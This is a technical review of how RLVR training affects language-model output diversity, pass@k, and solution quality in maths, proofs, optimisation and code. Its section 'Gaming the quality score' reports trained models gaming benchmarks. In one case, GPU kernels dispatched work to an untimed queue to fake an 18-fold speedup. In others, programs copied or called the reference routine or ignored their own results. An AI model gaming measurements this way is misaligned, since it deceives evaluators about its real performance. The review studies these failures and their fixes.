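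The solution that becomes the favourite is partly predictable. Hou and Tang compared the models' answers with a simple search that first fills the item that has the fewest possible values, tries values in the order the puzzle lists them, and stops at the first complete solution. On new puzzles, this rule matched the most common answer in 63% to 69% of cases for the three main models, against 21% for a uniform choice. Reversing the order of the values moved the answers by 42 to 49 percentage points towards the solution that the search would now reach first.

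Models from different families also tended to have the same favourite. Any two of the three main models agreed on 63% to 81% of these puzzles, compared with about 30% if one of the two chose uniformly at random. Luck in small training groups would give separately trained models different favourites, so the agreement probably has another cause, such as similar training text or similar ways of working through a puzzle.

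## Does training raise the chance of success over many attempts, or only on the first?

For a single problem, pass@k depends only on the success rate p, so losing distinct solutions does not lower pass@k unless p also falls. Across a set of problems, however, average pass@1 can rise while average pass@k falls if training raises p on some problems and lowers it on others.

Suppose a set contains two problems, and training moves their success rates from 0.5 and 0.02 to 0.95 and 0.001.

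| Attempts, k | Average pass@k before training | Average pass@k after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26% | 48% |
| 3 | 47% | 50% |
| 4 | 51% | 50% |
| 64 | 86% | 53% |
| 256 | 99.7% | 61% |
| 4,096 | 100% | 99% |

With one attempt, the gain of 45 points on the first problem far outweighs the loss of 2 points on the second. With 256 attempts, the base model is already certain to solve the first problem, so training adds nothing there, and it lowers the chance of solving the second from 99% to 23%. The curves cross at four attempts. By 4,096 attempts the trained policy has almost caught up, because its success rate on the second problem is 0.001 rather than zero.

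Dang and colleagues prove that average pass@k is at most 1 − (F² + V)^(k/2), where F is the average failure rate and V is the variance of the success rate across problems. The bound is exact at k = 2 but can mislead at larger k. At k = 4, the bound rises from 63% before training to 75% after, although actual pass@4 falls slightly. At large k, pass@k depends on how many problems have a success rate close to zero, which the variance measures only roughly.

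### How success can fall on a problem

RLVR can lower p on some problems even though it never rewards a wrong output. Liu (2026) proves in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* that p would never fall on any problem if each problem had its own policy and training followed the exact gradient. But a real network shares its parameters across problems and learns from small groups of outputs. At p = 0.02, most groups of eight contain no accepted output, so GRPO rarely learns from the problem, while updates on easier problems keep changing the shared parameters. Zhou (2026) predicted in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* that p would fall mainly on problems that the base model solves between about 0.2% and 10% of the time. Three GRPO runs with a 7-billion-parameter model fit the prediction.

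Liu also proves a stronger result for a simplified policy that chooses among fixed strategies with the same probabilities on every problem. If each strategy is the only one that solves some of the problems, any change that raises average pass@1 must lower p on at least one problem, because probability given to one strategy comes from another. If the hardest problems also depend on strategies with below-average success, the base model must overtake the trained policy at large k. Liu concludes that reinforcement learning can raise pass@1 only by lowering pass@k.

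That conclusion depends heavily on the simplifications. A language model can choose its strategy after reading the problem, and training can make a strategy work more often. In Zhou and Li's Countdown experiment, the policy got better at reaching a solution from a given opening. The theorem explains how a crossover can arise without proving that one must.

### The case that training adds nothing new

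Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with versions trained by RLVR. On six mathematics benchmarks, the trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them within tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of undergraduate science and mathematics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9% ahead with 128 attempts. Coding and visual tasks showed the same pattern. In a separate run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell, so unfamiliar test problems can't be the only reason trained models do worse over many attempts.

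Yue and colleagues conclude that RLVR raises the probability of solutions the base model could already produce, without adding new ones. On the 2024 AIME, the base model solved nearly all the problems that the trained model solved. It also gave high probability to the trained model's outputs, although this test covered only two problems.

Changing the training recipe made little difference. Across six algorithms, the gap between the trained model's pass@1 and the base model's pass@256 stayed between 42.6 and 43.9 points. Using 32 outputs per prompt instead of eight raised pass@k slightly. Adding a penalty for moving away from the base model (β = 0.001) left pass@1 about the same but, surprisingly, lowered pass@128 sharply. Raising the sampling temperature until the trained model's outputs were as random as the base model's helped only a little. By contrast, a model trained to imitate the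 stronger DeepSeek-R1 scored well above its base model at every k.

*The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) counts the problems a model could solve only after training and those it could solve only before. The model produced up to 8,192 outputs per mathematics problem and up to 16,384 per problem on some puzzles. A problem counts as solved if at least one output is correct.

| Trained model | Solved before and after | Gained | Lost | Never solved |
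|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL, 1.5 billion parameters | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 |
| AceReason-Nemotron, 7 billion | 2,715 | 28 | 56 | 605 |
| Skywork-OR1, 7 billion | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 607 |
| AceReason-Nemotron, 14 billion | 2,418 | 8 | 23 | 501 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus, 14 billion | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 |

(The paper calls these counts "completions", but the mathematics counts add up to 1,547, the number of problems in its six mathematics benchmarks.)

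A problem that a model barely solves can switch columns by chance. If training had changed nothing, gains and losses would be equal on average. Finding 48 gains against 175 losses is strong evidence of a net loss, while 16 against 23 could easily be chance. Even ProRL still solved 93% of the problems that its base model had solved.

### Lucky answers

Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random would have a 0.1% chance of being right on each attempt. Its pass@k would be 23% with 256 attempts, 64% with 1,024 and 99.97% with 8,192. With that many attempts, it would probably score higher on the 2024 AIME than both models tested by Wu and colleagues, who report that the base model solved 28 of the 30 problems (93.3%) and ProRL solved 25 (83.3%).

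With that many attempts, a model that occasionally reasons correctly can have the same pass@k as one that gives many different answers and is sometimes right by luck, so the result doesn't show that the models were guessing. A policy that learns to give the same answer each time will have fewer lucky successes, so its pass@k can fall without any loss of ability.

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues) argues that training raises the chance of success over many attempts when success requires correct reasoning as well as a correct answer. The paper calls this measure CoT-Pass@K and uses an 8-billion-parameter language model to judge the reasoning, checking each output several times. It compares a 32-billion-parameter model before and after training with DAPO. The base model caught up with the trained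 model on ordinary pass@k, which checks only the answer, but the trained model stayed ahead on CoT-Pass@K for the 2024 and 2025 AIME at every k up to 1,024.

The advantage was much less clear on other benchmarks. On two easier mathematics benchmarks, the base model could solve the problems with sound reasoning if it had enough attempts, and on Minerva the trained model showed no improvement. The judge can also make mistakes, and a problem counts as solved if the judge accepts just one faulty argument in 1,024 attempts. Wen and colleagues inspected some of the disputed outputs by hand and agreed with the judge's rejections.

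Yue and colleagues had anticipated this objection and read the reasoning themselves on problems with success rates below 5%. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, the base model solved 25 such problems and gave at least one sound derivation for 24 of them. On the 2024 AIME, it reasoned soundly on five of the six problems they could judge clearly, while the trained model did so on four of six. Guessing therefore explains little of the base model's success on hard GSM8K problems, but six AIME problems are too few to support the same conclusion there.

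Coding gives clearer evidence, because a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck, but the results still conflict. Yue and colleagues found that base models overtook trained ones on LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of competitive programming problems. Wen and colleagues found that AceReason-Nemotron-7B stayed above its starting model on most versions of the same benchmark, up to 1,024 attempts. The two groups tested different trained models, so the training recipe may explain the disagreement.

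### Gains hidden by overtraining

*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* argues that average pass@256 can fall even while a model learns to solve new problems. In its experiments, a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model was trained for 20 passes through a training set, with eight outputs per problem. Between the fifth pass and the twentieth, average pass@1 on two harder benchmarks rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

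The explanation rests on the marginal value of raising p, which is k(1 − p)^(k−1), the same factor as in the gradient of pass@k. For pass@1 it is 1 at every p, so an improvement on an easy problem counts as much as one on a hard problem. For pass@256 it depends enormously on p:

| Success rate, p | Marginal value for pass@256 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 256 |
| 0.001 | 198 |
| 0.02 | 1.5 |
| 0.125 | 0.0000000000004 |

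If one of eight outputs passes, the estimated success rate is 0.125, and further training on that problem can barely raise pass@256. It can still change the shared parameters in ways that harm other problems. An estimate from eight outputs is crude, so the paper also averages the marginal value over the success rates compatible with each result, treating all values of p as equally likely beforehand. The average is 8.7 after no successes in eight, 0.27 after one, and below 0.01 after two or more. The paper's proposed training method, Bayesian Boundary Gating, weights problems by these averages.

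In one experiment, the model trained only on problems where all eight of its current outputs failed. Its pass@256, the chance that at least one of 256 attempts passes, ended above the base model's on the difficult benchmarks. Training only on problems with more successes tended to lower pass@256, and the drop grew with the success rate.

With GRPO, the model would have learned nothing from groups in which every output failed. This experiment instead gave every wrong output a reward of −1 without subtracting the group's average, so each update made the sampled wrong outputs less likely. The training never directly reinforced a correct output. Training on a checker's verdicts can therefore raise pass@256 above the base model's, but part of the rise may come from spreading probability over more answers, which also produces more lucky guesses. The scoring also made lucky guesses more likely to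 be counted as correct, because it accepted an output if any of its boxed answers matched. Each method had only one training run.

The paper also reports results for individual problems. The base model solved 711 of 976 test problems within 256 attempts. After 20 training passes, the policy solved 38 of the remaining 265 but no longer solved 152 of the 711. It produced at least two correct outputs for 17 of the 38 newly solved problems, which the paper treats as harder to explain by luck.

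Luck could still account for many of these cases, because a problem with a 1% chance of success per attempt yields no success in 256 attempts about 8% of the time. A fairer test compares the clearest changes in each direction. Three problems went from no correct outputs to at least five, while 32 went from at least five to none. If training had changed nothing, the two counts would be equal on average, so the losses are real, but the evidence for gains on individual problems is weak. The experiment on all-fail problems is better evidence that RLVR can extend the range of problems a model solves.

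### Which crossovers are real?

The apparent crossovers also need to be tested, because they could be due to chance. Estimates of pass@k at neighbouring values of k come from the same outputs, so separate error bars at each k cannot show that two curves cross. Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, uses a confidence band for the whole curve and counts a crossover as real only if the trained model is reliably ahead at some k and reliably behind at a larger one.

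Yang re-examined nine public models, including four that Yue and colleagues had used. The curves of all four appeared to cross, at between 25 and 74 attempts, but only one model met the requirement, and it no longer did after a correction for the number of models tested. Failing to meet the requirement doesn't show that there was no loss. In a simulation for one of the other models, the experiment had only a 21% chance of detecting a loss of the estimated size.

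The limit on output length can also create or hide a crossover. On the same 1,000 problems, a trained model called DeepScaleR showed no crossover with a limit of about 8,000 tokens, an uncertain one with 16,000, and a statistically supported one with 32,000. The shortest limit cut off 31% of the base model's outputs and 12% of the trained model's. Because a cut-off output usually counts as a failure, a short limit makes the trained model look better relative to the base model.

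Yang then used the longest limit on 1,060 competition problems that were not in DeepScaleR's training data, with 128 outputs per problem.

| Trained model | Change in pass@1, points | Change in pass@128, points | Supported crossover? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR, 1.5 billion parameters | +7.6 | −2.0 | Yes |
| ProRL, 1.5 billion | +11.4 | −2.1 | Yes |
| AceReason-Nemotron, 7 billion | +5.3 | +0.8 | No |
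| Skywork-OR1, 7 billion | +3.7 | −0.1 | No |

In a controlled experiment, Yang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with four versions of GRPO and tested it on 3,000 new problems. All four trained models fell behind the base model at about 200 attempts per problem and were still behind at 4,096. The same model trained with supervised fine-tuning stayed ahead of the base model throughout.

The losses resemble the example at the start of this section. The base model solved each of two AIME problems in 14 of 128 attempts. After ProRL's training, it solved one 105 times and the other not once. Across the models Yang studied, the trained models fell behind at large k because they kept repeating a wrong answer on 2–3% of the previously solved problems. On other problems that the base model had solved only once, the success rate typically rose two- to sevenfold.

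In Countdown, supplying an opening often brought back a solution that the policy had stopped producing. Here, the policy still failed on most of the lost problems when given up to 4,096 tokens of the base model's successful reasoning. More than 99% of the outputs on these problems ended normally with a boxed answer, so the length limit did not cause the failures. However, Yang's checker reads only final answers, so some of the base model's original successes may have been lucky.

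### Longer and larger runs

One reply to Yue and colleagues is that their models had not trained for long enough. ProRL tests this with unusually long training and periodic resets of the reference model. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) cites its developers' report that ProRL found solutions that sampling the base model did not, with the largest gains where the base model struggled. Wu and colleagues confirm gains on a few kinds of puzzle, including 20-vertex graph colouring, but ProRL also lost more problems than any other model in their comparison. Long training therefore appears to have expanded the set of problems the model could solve on some tasks and shrunk it on others.

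*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) also reports a benefit from longer training. After accuracy had apparently levelled off at 30.0%, another 2,000 steps raised it to 40.8%. A separate test in the paper supports Yue and colleagues. A model got 29 GSM8K problems right only after training, but the base model solved all 29 within 64 attempts.

Results from larger models are mixed. In the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that Zhou and Li studied, training raised pass@1 but barely changed pass@64, which went from 75.4% to 76.0%. In a 14-billion-parameter version, pass@1 rose by 17 points and pass@64 stayed at 77.4%. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), 200 steps of training a different 14-billion-parameter model raised pass@1 by 2.1 points and lowered pass@64 from 66.7% to 63.3%. None of the models in these comparisons has more than 32 billion parameters, so the results are weak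 evidence about the largest training runs.

### What an oracle could get from the same model

Pass@k measures how often at least one of k independent samples is correct, and independent sampling often wastes attempts by repeating an answer. Suppose a model answers 12 with probability 0.6, 15 with probability 0.3 and something else otherwise, and the correct answer is 15. Two samples include 15 only 51% of the time. Someone who knew the model's probabilities, but not the correct answer, could submit the two most likely answers, 12 and 15, and always succeed.

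Dang and colleagues describe such an oracle in *Assessing Diversity Collapse in Reasoning* and estimated how well it would do. The oracle adds up the probabilities of all outputs that lead to each final answer, then submits the k most likely answers. They tested Gemma-2-2B, a 2-billion-parameter model, on GSM8K and took the best result from several stages of supervised fine-tuning.

| Method | pass@2 | pass@4 |
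|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling from the likelier tokens | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| Oracle | 0.76 | 0.83 |

Two other common sampling methods did no better than the first row. The oracle's two guesses succeeded more often than four ordinary samples, so the model often ranked the correct answer second when sampling missed it. A fall in pass@k can therefore mean that a model repeats the same wrong answer more often, even if it still ranks the correct answer highly. Dang and colleagues did not measure how much of the loss after RLVR an oracle would recover. An oracle would recover little on problems like the AIME one that ProRL never solved in 128 attempts, unless the correct answer was still among the model's few most likely answers.

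## How far is an accepted output from the best one?

A pass/fail checker gives every accepted output the same reward, whether a program is fast or slow, or a delivery route is long or short. Suppose each accepted output also has a quality, such as speed or shortness, where higher is better. The optimality gap of a sampled output is the quality of the best accepted output minus its own. For a quantity where lower is better, such as route length, researchers usually report a relative gap, (value − lowest value)/lowest value. Several outputs can tie for best. In the business-software tasks of *Anchor* (2026), for example, two suppliers may offer the same goods at the same price and with the same delivery time.

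### The best of k draws

Suppose every draw is accepted and quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1. The chance that all k independent draws have quality below t is t^k, so the best of them averages

∫₀¹ (1 − t^k) dt = k/(k + 1)

With k draws, the average gap is 1/(k + 1), which is 0.5 for one draw and 0.11 for eight. These figures hold only if the draws differ. The table compares three policies whose outputs always pass, assuming that a favoured output is equally likely to have any quality from 0 to 1.

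| Policy | Average quality of one draw | Average best of eight |
|---|---|---|
| Even spread over many accepted outputs | 0.50 | 0.89 |
| 90% on one output, the rest spread over many | 0.50 | 0.61 |
| Always the same output | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Pass@8 is 100% for all three. A policy that always wrote the best output would have no gap and no need for variety.

A larger accepted set makes success easier but can make the best output rarer after training. In the 1,000-output example, the best output starts with probability 0.001 regardless of how many others pass. If training reaches the filtered model, that probability rises to 1/m for m accepted outputs. With ten accepted outputs, the first success takes 100 draws on average before training, and eight draws from the trained policy include the best output 57% of the time. With 500 accepted outputs, the first success takes only two draws on average,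 but eight draws from the trained policy include the best output just 1.6% of the time.

This matters less if a nearly best output will do, because the top tenth of a larger set is also larger. It matters more if most of the extra outputs are poor, as when a looser time limit admits slow programs. Routing is an extreme case. A salesman can visit 20 cities in 2.4 × 10^18 valid orders, but if only one round trip is shortest, a random order gives it about once in 6 × 10^16 tries.

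### Feasible and optimal answers

In combinatorial optimisation, an answer is feasible if it satisfies all the constraints, and its quality is measured separately by its objective value. *Forge* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on ten such tasks, including route planning, meeting scheduling and graph colouring. It scored each feasible answer by its quality relative to the answer from a fast approximate solver, and each infeasible answer as 0. The last column shows the average score divided by the share of feasible answers.

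| Training | Feasible answers | Average score, out of 100 | Quality per feasible answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.6% | 14.6 | 0.49 |
| Pass/fail reward | 86.6% | 17.8 | 0.21 |
| Quality reward | 93.1% | 46.6 | 0.50 |
| Imitation of good solutions | 56.8% | 43.0 | 0.76 |

The pass/fail reward almost tripled the share of feasible answers, but the average feasible answer became much worse. A likely cause is that many of these tasks have easy, poor answers. Giving every vertex of a graph its own colour, for example, always satisfies the rules of graph colouring but uses the most colours possible. Newly solved tasks that are harder to solve well could also explain part of the drop, but they are a less likely cause, because the average score would have been at least 35 instead of 17.8 if the average quality of feasible answers had stayed the same within each of the benchmark's five categories.

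The quality reward also left a large gap. It gave −1.5 for an infeasible answer and between 0 and 1 for a feasible one, so making an answer feasible raised the reward more than any improvement to a feasible answer could. The imitating model wrote fewer feasible answers, but they were better, though the problems they answered may also have been easier. The reference solver is approximate, so a ratio of 1 does not mean an answer is optimal.

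In *Large Language Models as End-to-end Combinatorial Optimization Solvers*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2025) first trained a 7-billion-parameter model to imitate 500,000 solver solutions per problem type. After this stage, many of its answers broke a constraint only slightly, for example by loading a vehicle just above capacity. The researchers then trained the model with GRPO, using a reward that summed credit for each satisfied constraint and credit for a small optimality gap.

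| Problem | After imitation: feasible, gap | After reinforcement learning | Best of eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle routing | 59%, 6.0% | 80%, 8.3% | 100%, 4.5% |
| Orienteering (best stops within a distance limit) | 54%, 2.3% | 92%, 4.3% | 100%, 1.9% |
| Flow-shop scheduling | 100%, 2.2% | 100%, 2.1% | 100%, 1.0% |
| Job-shop scheduling | 100%, 11.0% | 100%, 10.9% | 100%, 8.2% |

The average gap rose on the two routing problems while feasibility improved. Jiang and colleagues attribute the rise to the newly feasible answers, because the share of instances solved within a given gap did not fall noticeably. If the vehicle-routing instances that were already feasible kept their 6.0% average gap, the newly feasible ones averaged about 15%.

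Eight draws halved the gap in flow-shop scheduling but cut it by only a quarter in job-shop scheduling. On a standard set of job-shop problems with 15 jobs and 15 machines, the gap was 14.2% with eight draws and 11.3% with 64. Under the even spread, going from eight draws to 64 would have cut the gap about sevenfold. Nearly all of the policy's outputs therefore shared most of the remaining gap, and more sampling would close it slowly at best.

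### Variety and the shortest proof

In formal proving, training can improve a typical sample but worsen the best one. Systems trained only to produce correct proofs often write very long ones. In *ProofOptimizer*, Gu, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) trained a model to shorten such proofs and used Lean to check the results. Repeated shortening cut proof length by an average of 87% on miniF2F, a benchmark of competition mathematics, and 57% on the harder PutnamBench.

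The table shows the average reduction in proof length in a single round for three training methods. Expert iteration fine-tunes the model on the shortest valid result of four attempts per proof. Reinforcement learning rewards the model for the fraction of the proof it removes. The third method applies reinforcement learning directly to the test proofs.

| Training | PutnamBench, one draw | PutnamBench, best of 32 | miniF2F, one draw | miniF2F, best of 32 |
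|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert iteration | 8.2% | 26.3% | 49.0% | 72.3% |
| Reinforcement learning | 14.9% | 21.1% | 63.6% | 70.9% |
| Reinforcement learning on the test proofs | 23.8% | 24.2% | 72.5% | 73.4% |

On PutnamBench, drawing 32 outputs instead of one raised the score by 18 points after expert iteration, but by only 0.4 points after training on the test proofs. Expert iteration had the lowest score with one output and the highest with 32. On miniF2F, training on the test proofs scored highest in both cases, so a policy with little variety can still do best if the outputs it concentrates on are good.

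### Rewarding fast programs

*RLPF* (2026) notes that training for code still mostly rewards correctness and leaves speed to later evaluation. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (Chambon, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compared the speed of a model's programs with that of human submissions to competitive programming problems. After ordinary pass/fail training, a 7-billion-parameter model wrote correct programs 43.5% of the time. Of those correct programs, 41% were as fast as the faster half of human solutions and 4% were as fast as the fastest tenth, so they tended to be slower than people's.

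Only some ways of adding speed to the reward worked. The table shows the share of all outputs that were correct, and the shares that were both correct and fast.

| Reward | Correct | Correct and in fastest 50% | Correct and in fastest 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass/fail, original tests | 43.5% | 18.0% | 7.7% |
| Pass/fail, with added tests | 46.9% | 20.6% | 9.3% |
| Pass only if correct and in fastest 30% | 46.2% | 31.3% | 19.1% |
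| −1 if wrong, 0 to 1 by speed if correct | 47.6% | 24.3% | 12.7% |
| Separate rewards for correctness and speed, added | 35.8% | 25.4% | 15.1% |
| Speed alone | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The added reward lowered correctness by about 11 points because a fast but wrong program still received some reward. *Anchor* avoids this by giving no credit for optimality to an output that breaks any constraint.

The most successful reward for speed was a stricter pass/fail verdict, which accepted fewer programs. Chambon and colleagues think that continuous scores did worse because they carried timing noise into the updates. When they timed unchanged programs again on the training machines, the programs' rank among human solutions moved by an average of 41 percentage points, so they moved the timing to isolated machines. The stricter verdict has the usual drawback that fewer outputs pass, and at the start of training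 with such rewards, 40–50% of groups could have no difference in reward.

Speed training also improved the best of ten attempts, raising the share of problems with a correct program in the fastest 30% from 22.9% under ordinary training to 42.7%. The results held for two 32-billion-parameter models, but in one, correctness was lower with the strict speed reward (55.7%) than with pass/fail training on the same added tests (60.0%).

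### Objectives that reward the best of k

Rewarding quality does not ensure that training reinforces the best output most. *Reinforcement Learning without Ground-Truth Solutions can Improve LLMs* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "frequency dominance" for updates in which many copies of a mediocre solution outweigh one better solution. Suppose a group of eight contains one output with quality 1, four copies of a solution with quality 0.7, and three failures that score 0. The average is 0.475. Before rescaling, the best output has an advantage of 0.525, while the four copies have 0.225 each, or 0.9 in total, so the update reinforces the mediocre solution more.

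Lin and colleagues instead rank the outputs on each test, give the best one a reward of 1 and invalid ones −1, and keep the others between −0.5 and 0.5. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 12 programming contests that score how good a solution is. Its rating on other contests of this kind rose from 845 to 987. Training on raw scores raised it to only 903, and rewarding only the best output raised it to 926.

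Another approach changes the objective to max@k, the expected highest score among k draws. With pass/fail scores this is pass@k. Takashiro, Nishimori and colleagues (2026), in *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients*, write an output's gradient weight as

k · E[ max(0, its score − best score of k − 1 other draws) ]

An output therefore matters only to the extent that it would improve on the others. If quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1, an output of quality q has weight q^k. At k = 8, the weight is 0.43 for q = 0.9 and 0.004 for q = 0.5. Subtracting the average weight, 1/(k + 1), leaves a positive advantage only for outputs with quality above 0.76, whereas ordinary training on quality favours every output above 0.5.

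*Pass@K Policy Optimization* (Walder and Karkhanis, 2025) shows how to estimate the gradient from a group of n outputs by averaging over every subset of size k. The i-th lowest score is the maximum in C(i − 1, k − 1) of these subsets. With n = 8 and k = 4, the highest-scoring output is the best in 35 of the 70 subsets, and the second-highest is the best in 20. Takashiro and colleagues add a baseline that makes the advantages sum to zero. An output's advantage is then the average best score of the subsets that include it, minus the average best score of those that do not. When they trained a 3-billion-parameter model, the baseline cut the variance of the gradient by an average of 77% compared with an estimator from Walder and Karkhanis.

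For the group of eight above, the three schemes give these advantages:

| Output | Quality minus group average | Lin and colleagues' ranking | max@4 with baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| The best one | +0.525 | +1 | +0.300 |
| Each of the four copies | +0.225 | +0.2 | −0.043 |
| Each of the three failures | −0.475 | −1 | −0.043 |

Both alternatives give the best output more weight than the four copies combined. But max@4 penalises a failure no more than a mediocre success, because any four of the other outputs already include something at least as good as the copies. Max@4 can therefore lower the success rate.

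Walder and Karkhanis illustrate this risk with a policy that draws a number from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1. Training can move only the curve's centre. The score is the square of the number, or zero if the number is above 1. When the centre is chosen to maximise the average score of a single draw, about 8% of draws land above 1. When it is chosen to maximise the average best score from eight draws, the centre is closer to 1 and more than a third of draws land above it.

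Language models show a milder version. In *The Best of N Worlds*, Bagirov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on programming problems and scored each program by the share of tests it passed. On CodeContests, training with a max@k objective gave an average score of 0.370 for one sample and 0.718 for the best of 128. Ordinary GRPO gave 0.401 and 0.701, and the untrained model already scored 0.710 for the best of 128. Because the score gives partial credit to programs that fail some tests, the experiment does not measure quality among accepted outputs alone.

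A related objective suits searches that need only one excellent result. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (2026) maximises (1/β) · log E[exp(β · reward)], which approaches the average reward as β goes to zero and the maximum reward as β grows. (This β is unrelated to the penalty for moving away from the base model.) A large β makes early training unstable, but a small one makes the advantages close to zero later, when improvements are tiny. The method therefore adjusts β during training, as does *Evolving in Thought Space* (2026).

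### Gaming the quality score

A quality score gives training something new to exploit, because an output that fools the measurement can score higher than one that is actually better. *CUDA-L1* (2025) used reinforcement learning to speed up programs for graphics processors. The benchmark's timer covered only the main queue of work, so programs could appear fast by sending work to another queue. Of 250 generated programs, 82 did this, making the overall speedup appear to be 18-fold. Making the timer wait for every queue to finish closes this loophole.

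*Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) lists six other tricks. Some programs called the existing routine they were supposed to replace, and others ran a new routine but ignored its result.

Such tricks spread fastest when real successes are rare. In *Kevin* (2025), a smaller model often copied the reference program, and these copies were probably the only outputs with a positive reward on tasks it could not solve. GRPO's rescaling gives extra weight to outputs that are rewarded when few others are. Objectives that favour the best of k outputs have a similar weakness, because they give the most weight to the highest score even when a trick produced it.

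Requiring correctness before giving credit for speed does not prevent copying, because a copied program is correct. *Kevin* switched to a stronger model, but it still rewrote only the simple operations and left the compute-heavy ones to the standard library. *Kevin* then gave zero reward to any output that used the library's operations.

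## Which changes to training keep more accepted outputs in use, and at what cost?

Suppose a group of eight outputs contains five copies of one correct solution, A, one copy of another, B, and two failures. GRPO gives each accepted output an advantage of +0.58, so the five copies of A get a total advantage of 2.89 and B gets 0.58. Training can keep B in use by dividing this total more evenly between A and B, by updating less on prompts that the policy already solves, or by storing B and training on it again later. Developers can also ask the model for several answers at once, or blend the trained model with an earlier version.

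### Giving rare solutions a larger share

Lochab and colleagues call their method Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization (UCPO). For a prompt with success rate p, it maximises

log p − τ · KL(u ‖ q)

Here q is the policy's distribution over accepted outputs, u is the uniform distribution over the same outputs, and τ sets the strength of the penalty. The only optimum is a uniform spread over the accepted set. In practice, UCPO keeps GRPO's total push on the n accepted outputs in a group and divides it differently. Output i gets the share

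(1 − τ)/n + τ · (1/πᵢ) / (sum of 1/πⱼ over the accepted outputs)

so a less likely output gets more. Suppose the policy makes A five times as likely as B. At τ = 0.2, the value used in the experiments, each copy of A gets 15.3% of the push and B gets 23.3%, compared with 16.7% each under GRPO.

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* proposes inverse probability scaling as a remedy. The method divides each reward by the solution's frequency in the group, then applies GRPO as usual. If A has a frequency of 5/8 and B has a frequency of 1/8, each copy of A gets a reward of 1.6 and B gets 8. A floor on the frequency limits the largest rewards.

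| Method | Each copy of A | All five copies of A | B | Each failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | +0.58 | +2.89 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| UCPO, τ = 0.2 | +0.53 | +2.66 | +0.81 | −1.73 |
| Inverse scaling | −0.17 | −0.85 | +2.54 | −0.85 |
| Inverse scaling, floor of 0.2 | −0.02 | −0.09 | +2.34 | −1.13 |

Inverse scaling lowers the probability of A even though A is correct. When two solutions earn equal reward, the method moves each toward a probability of one half, so A's probability falls because A already makes up more than half of the group.

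UCPO has a much milder effect. If every output has its own score, the difference between the total pushes on A and B determines how fast A pulls ahead. That difference is 2.31 under GRPO and 1.85 under UCPO, so A still gains on B, but a fifth more slowly. The practical rule therefore does less to balance the outputs than the objective, whose optimum makes all correct outputs equally likely. In a simulation with 20 outputs, Lochab and colleagues found that UCPO kept the three correct ones nearly balanced, a better result than this calculation suggests.

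The two methods also differ when every output passes. If the two failures were more copies of A, GRPO's advantages would all be zero, so UCPO would have nothing to redistribute. Inverse scaling would give B an advantage of +2.65 and each copy of A −0.38.

### What the two methods achieved

Experiments on mathematics problems compared UCPO with several other remedies, using three models with up to 7 billion parameters. The table gives pass@1 and pass@64, in percent, averaged over five benchmarks.

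| Training | DeepSeek-distilled, 1.5 billion | DeepSeek-distilled, 7 billion | Qwen, 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 41.8 / 74.8 | 47.4 / 79.7 | 34.1 / 68.4 |
| UCPO | 39.7 / 78.3 | 47.6 / 83.3 | 33.9 / 73.2 |
| Entropy bonus in the advantage | 40.1 / 75.5 | 46.4 / 83.1 | 32.1 / 72.4 |
| F-GRPO | 39.1 / 77.4 | 46.7 / 81.2 | 31.8 / 71.6 |
| Pass@k objective | 35.1 / 77.9 | 42.7 / 79.9 | 28.8 / 71.1 |

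UCPO had the highest pass@64 on all three models. It lowered pass@1 by two points on the smallest model and barely lowered it on the other two. The paper's headline gain is 10 points of pass@64 on the 2024 AIME with the distilled 7-billion-parameter model, and the Qwen model gained 13. That AIME has only 30 problems, so the gains are three and four problems. Each training step took about as long as with GRPO.

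On the smallest model, average pass@64 across four benchmarks was 81.9% with GRPO, 84.5% at τ = 0.2, and 80.9% at τ = 0.5. Lochab and colleagues attribute the drop at τ = 0.5 to large, noisy weights on unlikely outputs.

These weights depend on the probability of the exact text, not on which solution it contains. Two outputs of thousands of tokens can differ in probability by a factor of billions even if they use the same method. Almost all of the τ part then goes to the least likely text. In a group with six accepted outputs, that text gets twice its GRPO advantage and the others get 0.8 times theirs. Even so, the share of formulas in AIME solutions that appeared in no other correct output rose from 15% to 22%, so the outputs did become more varied by that measure.

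Inverse scaling had larger effects on tasks where a program can identify each solution. In the HypoSpace benchmark, a model must propose hypotheses consistent with given evidence, and each problem has a complete list of valid answers. The table shows the share of these answers found in samples from the trained language model. FlowRL trains a policy to match a distribution set by the rewards.

| Task | GRPO | FlowRL | Inverse scaling |
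|---|---|---|---|
| Causal graphs that fit experimental data | 16.0% | 12.8% | 43.9% |
| 3D structures that fit a view from above | 31.6% | 26.9% | 90.0% |
| Boolean rules that fit observations | 9.5% | 10.7% | 60.7% |

This measure rises with the success rate as well as with variety, so it does not reveal the cost in pass@1.

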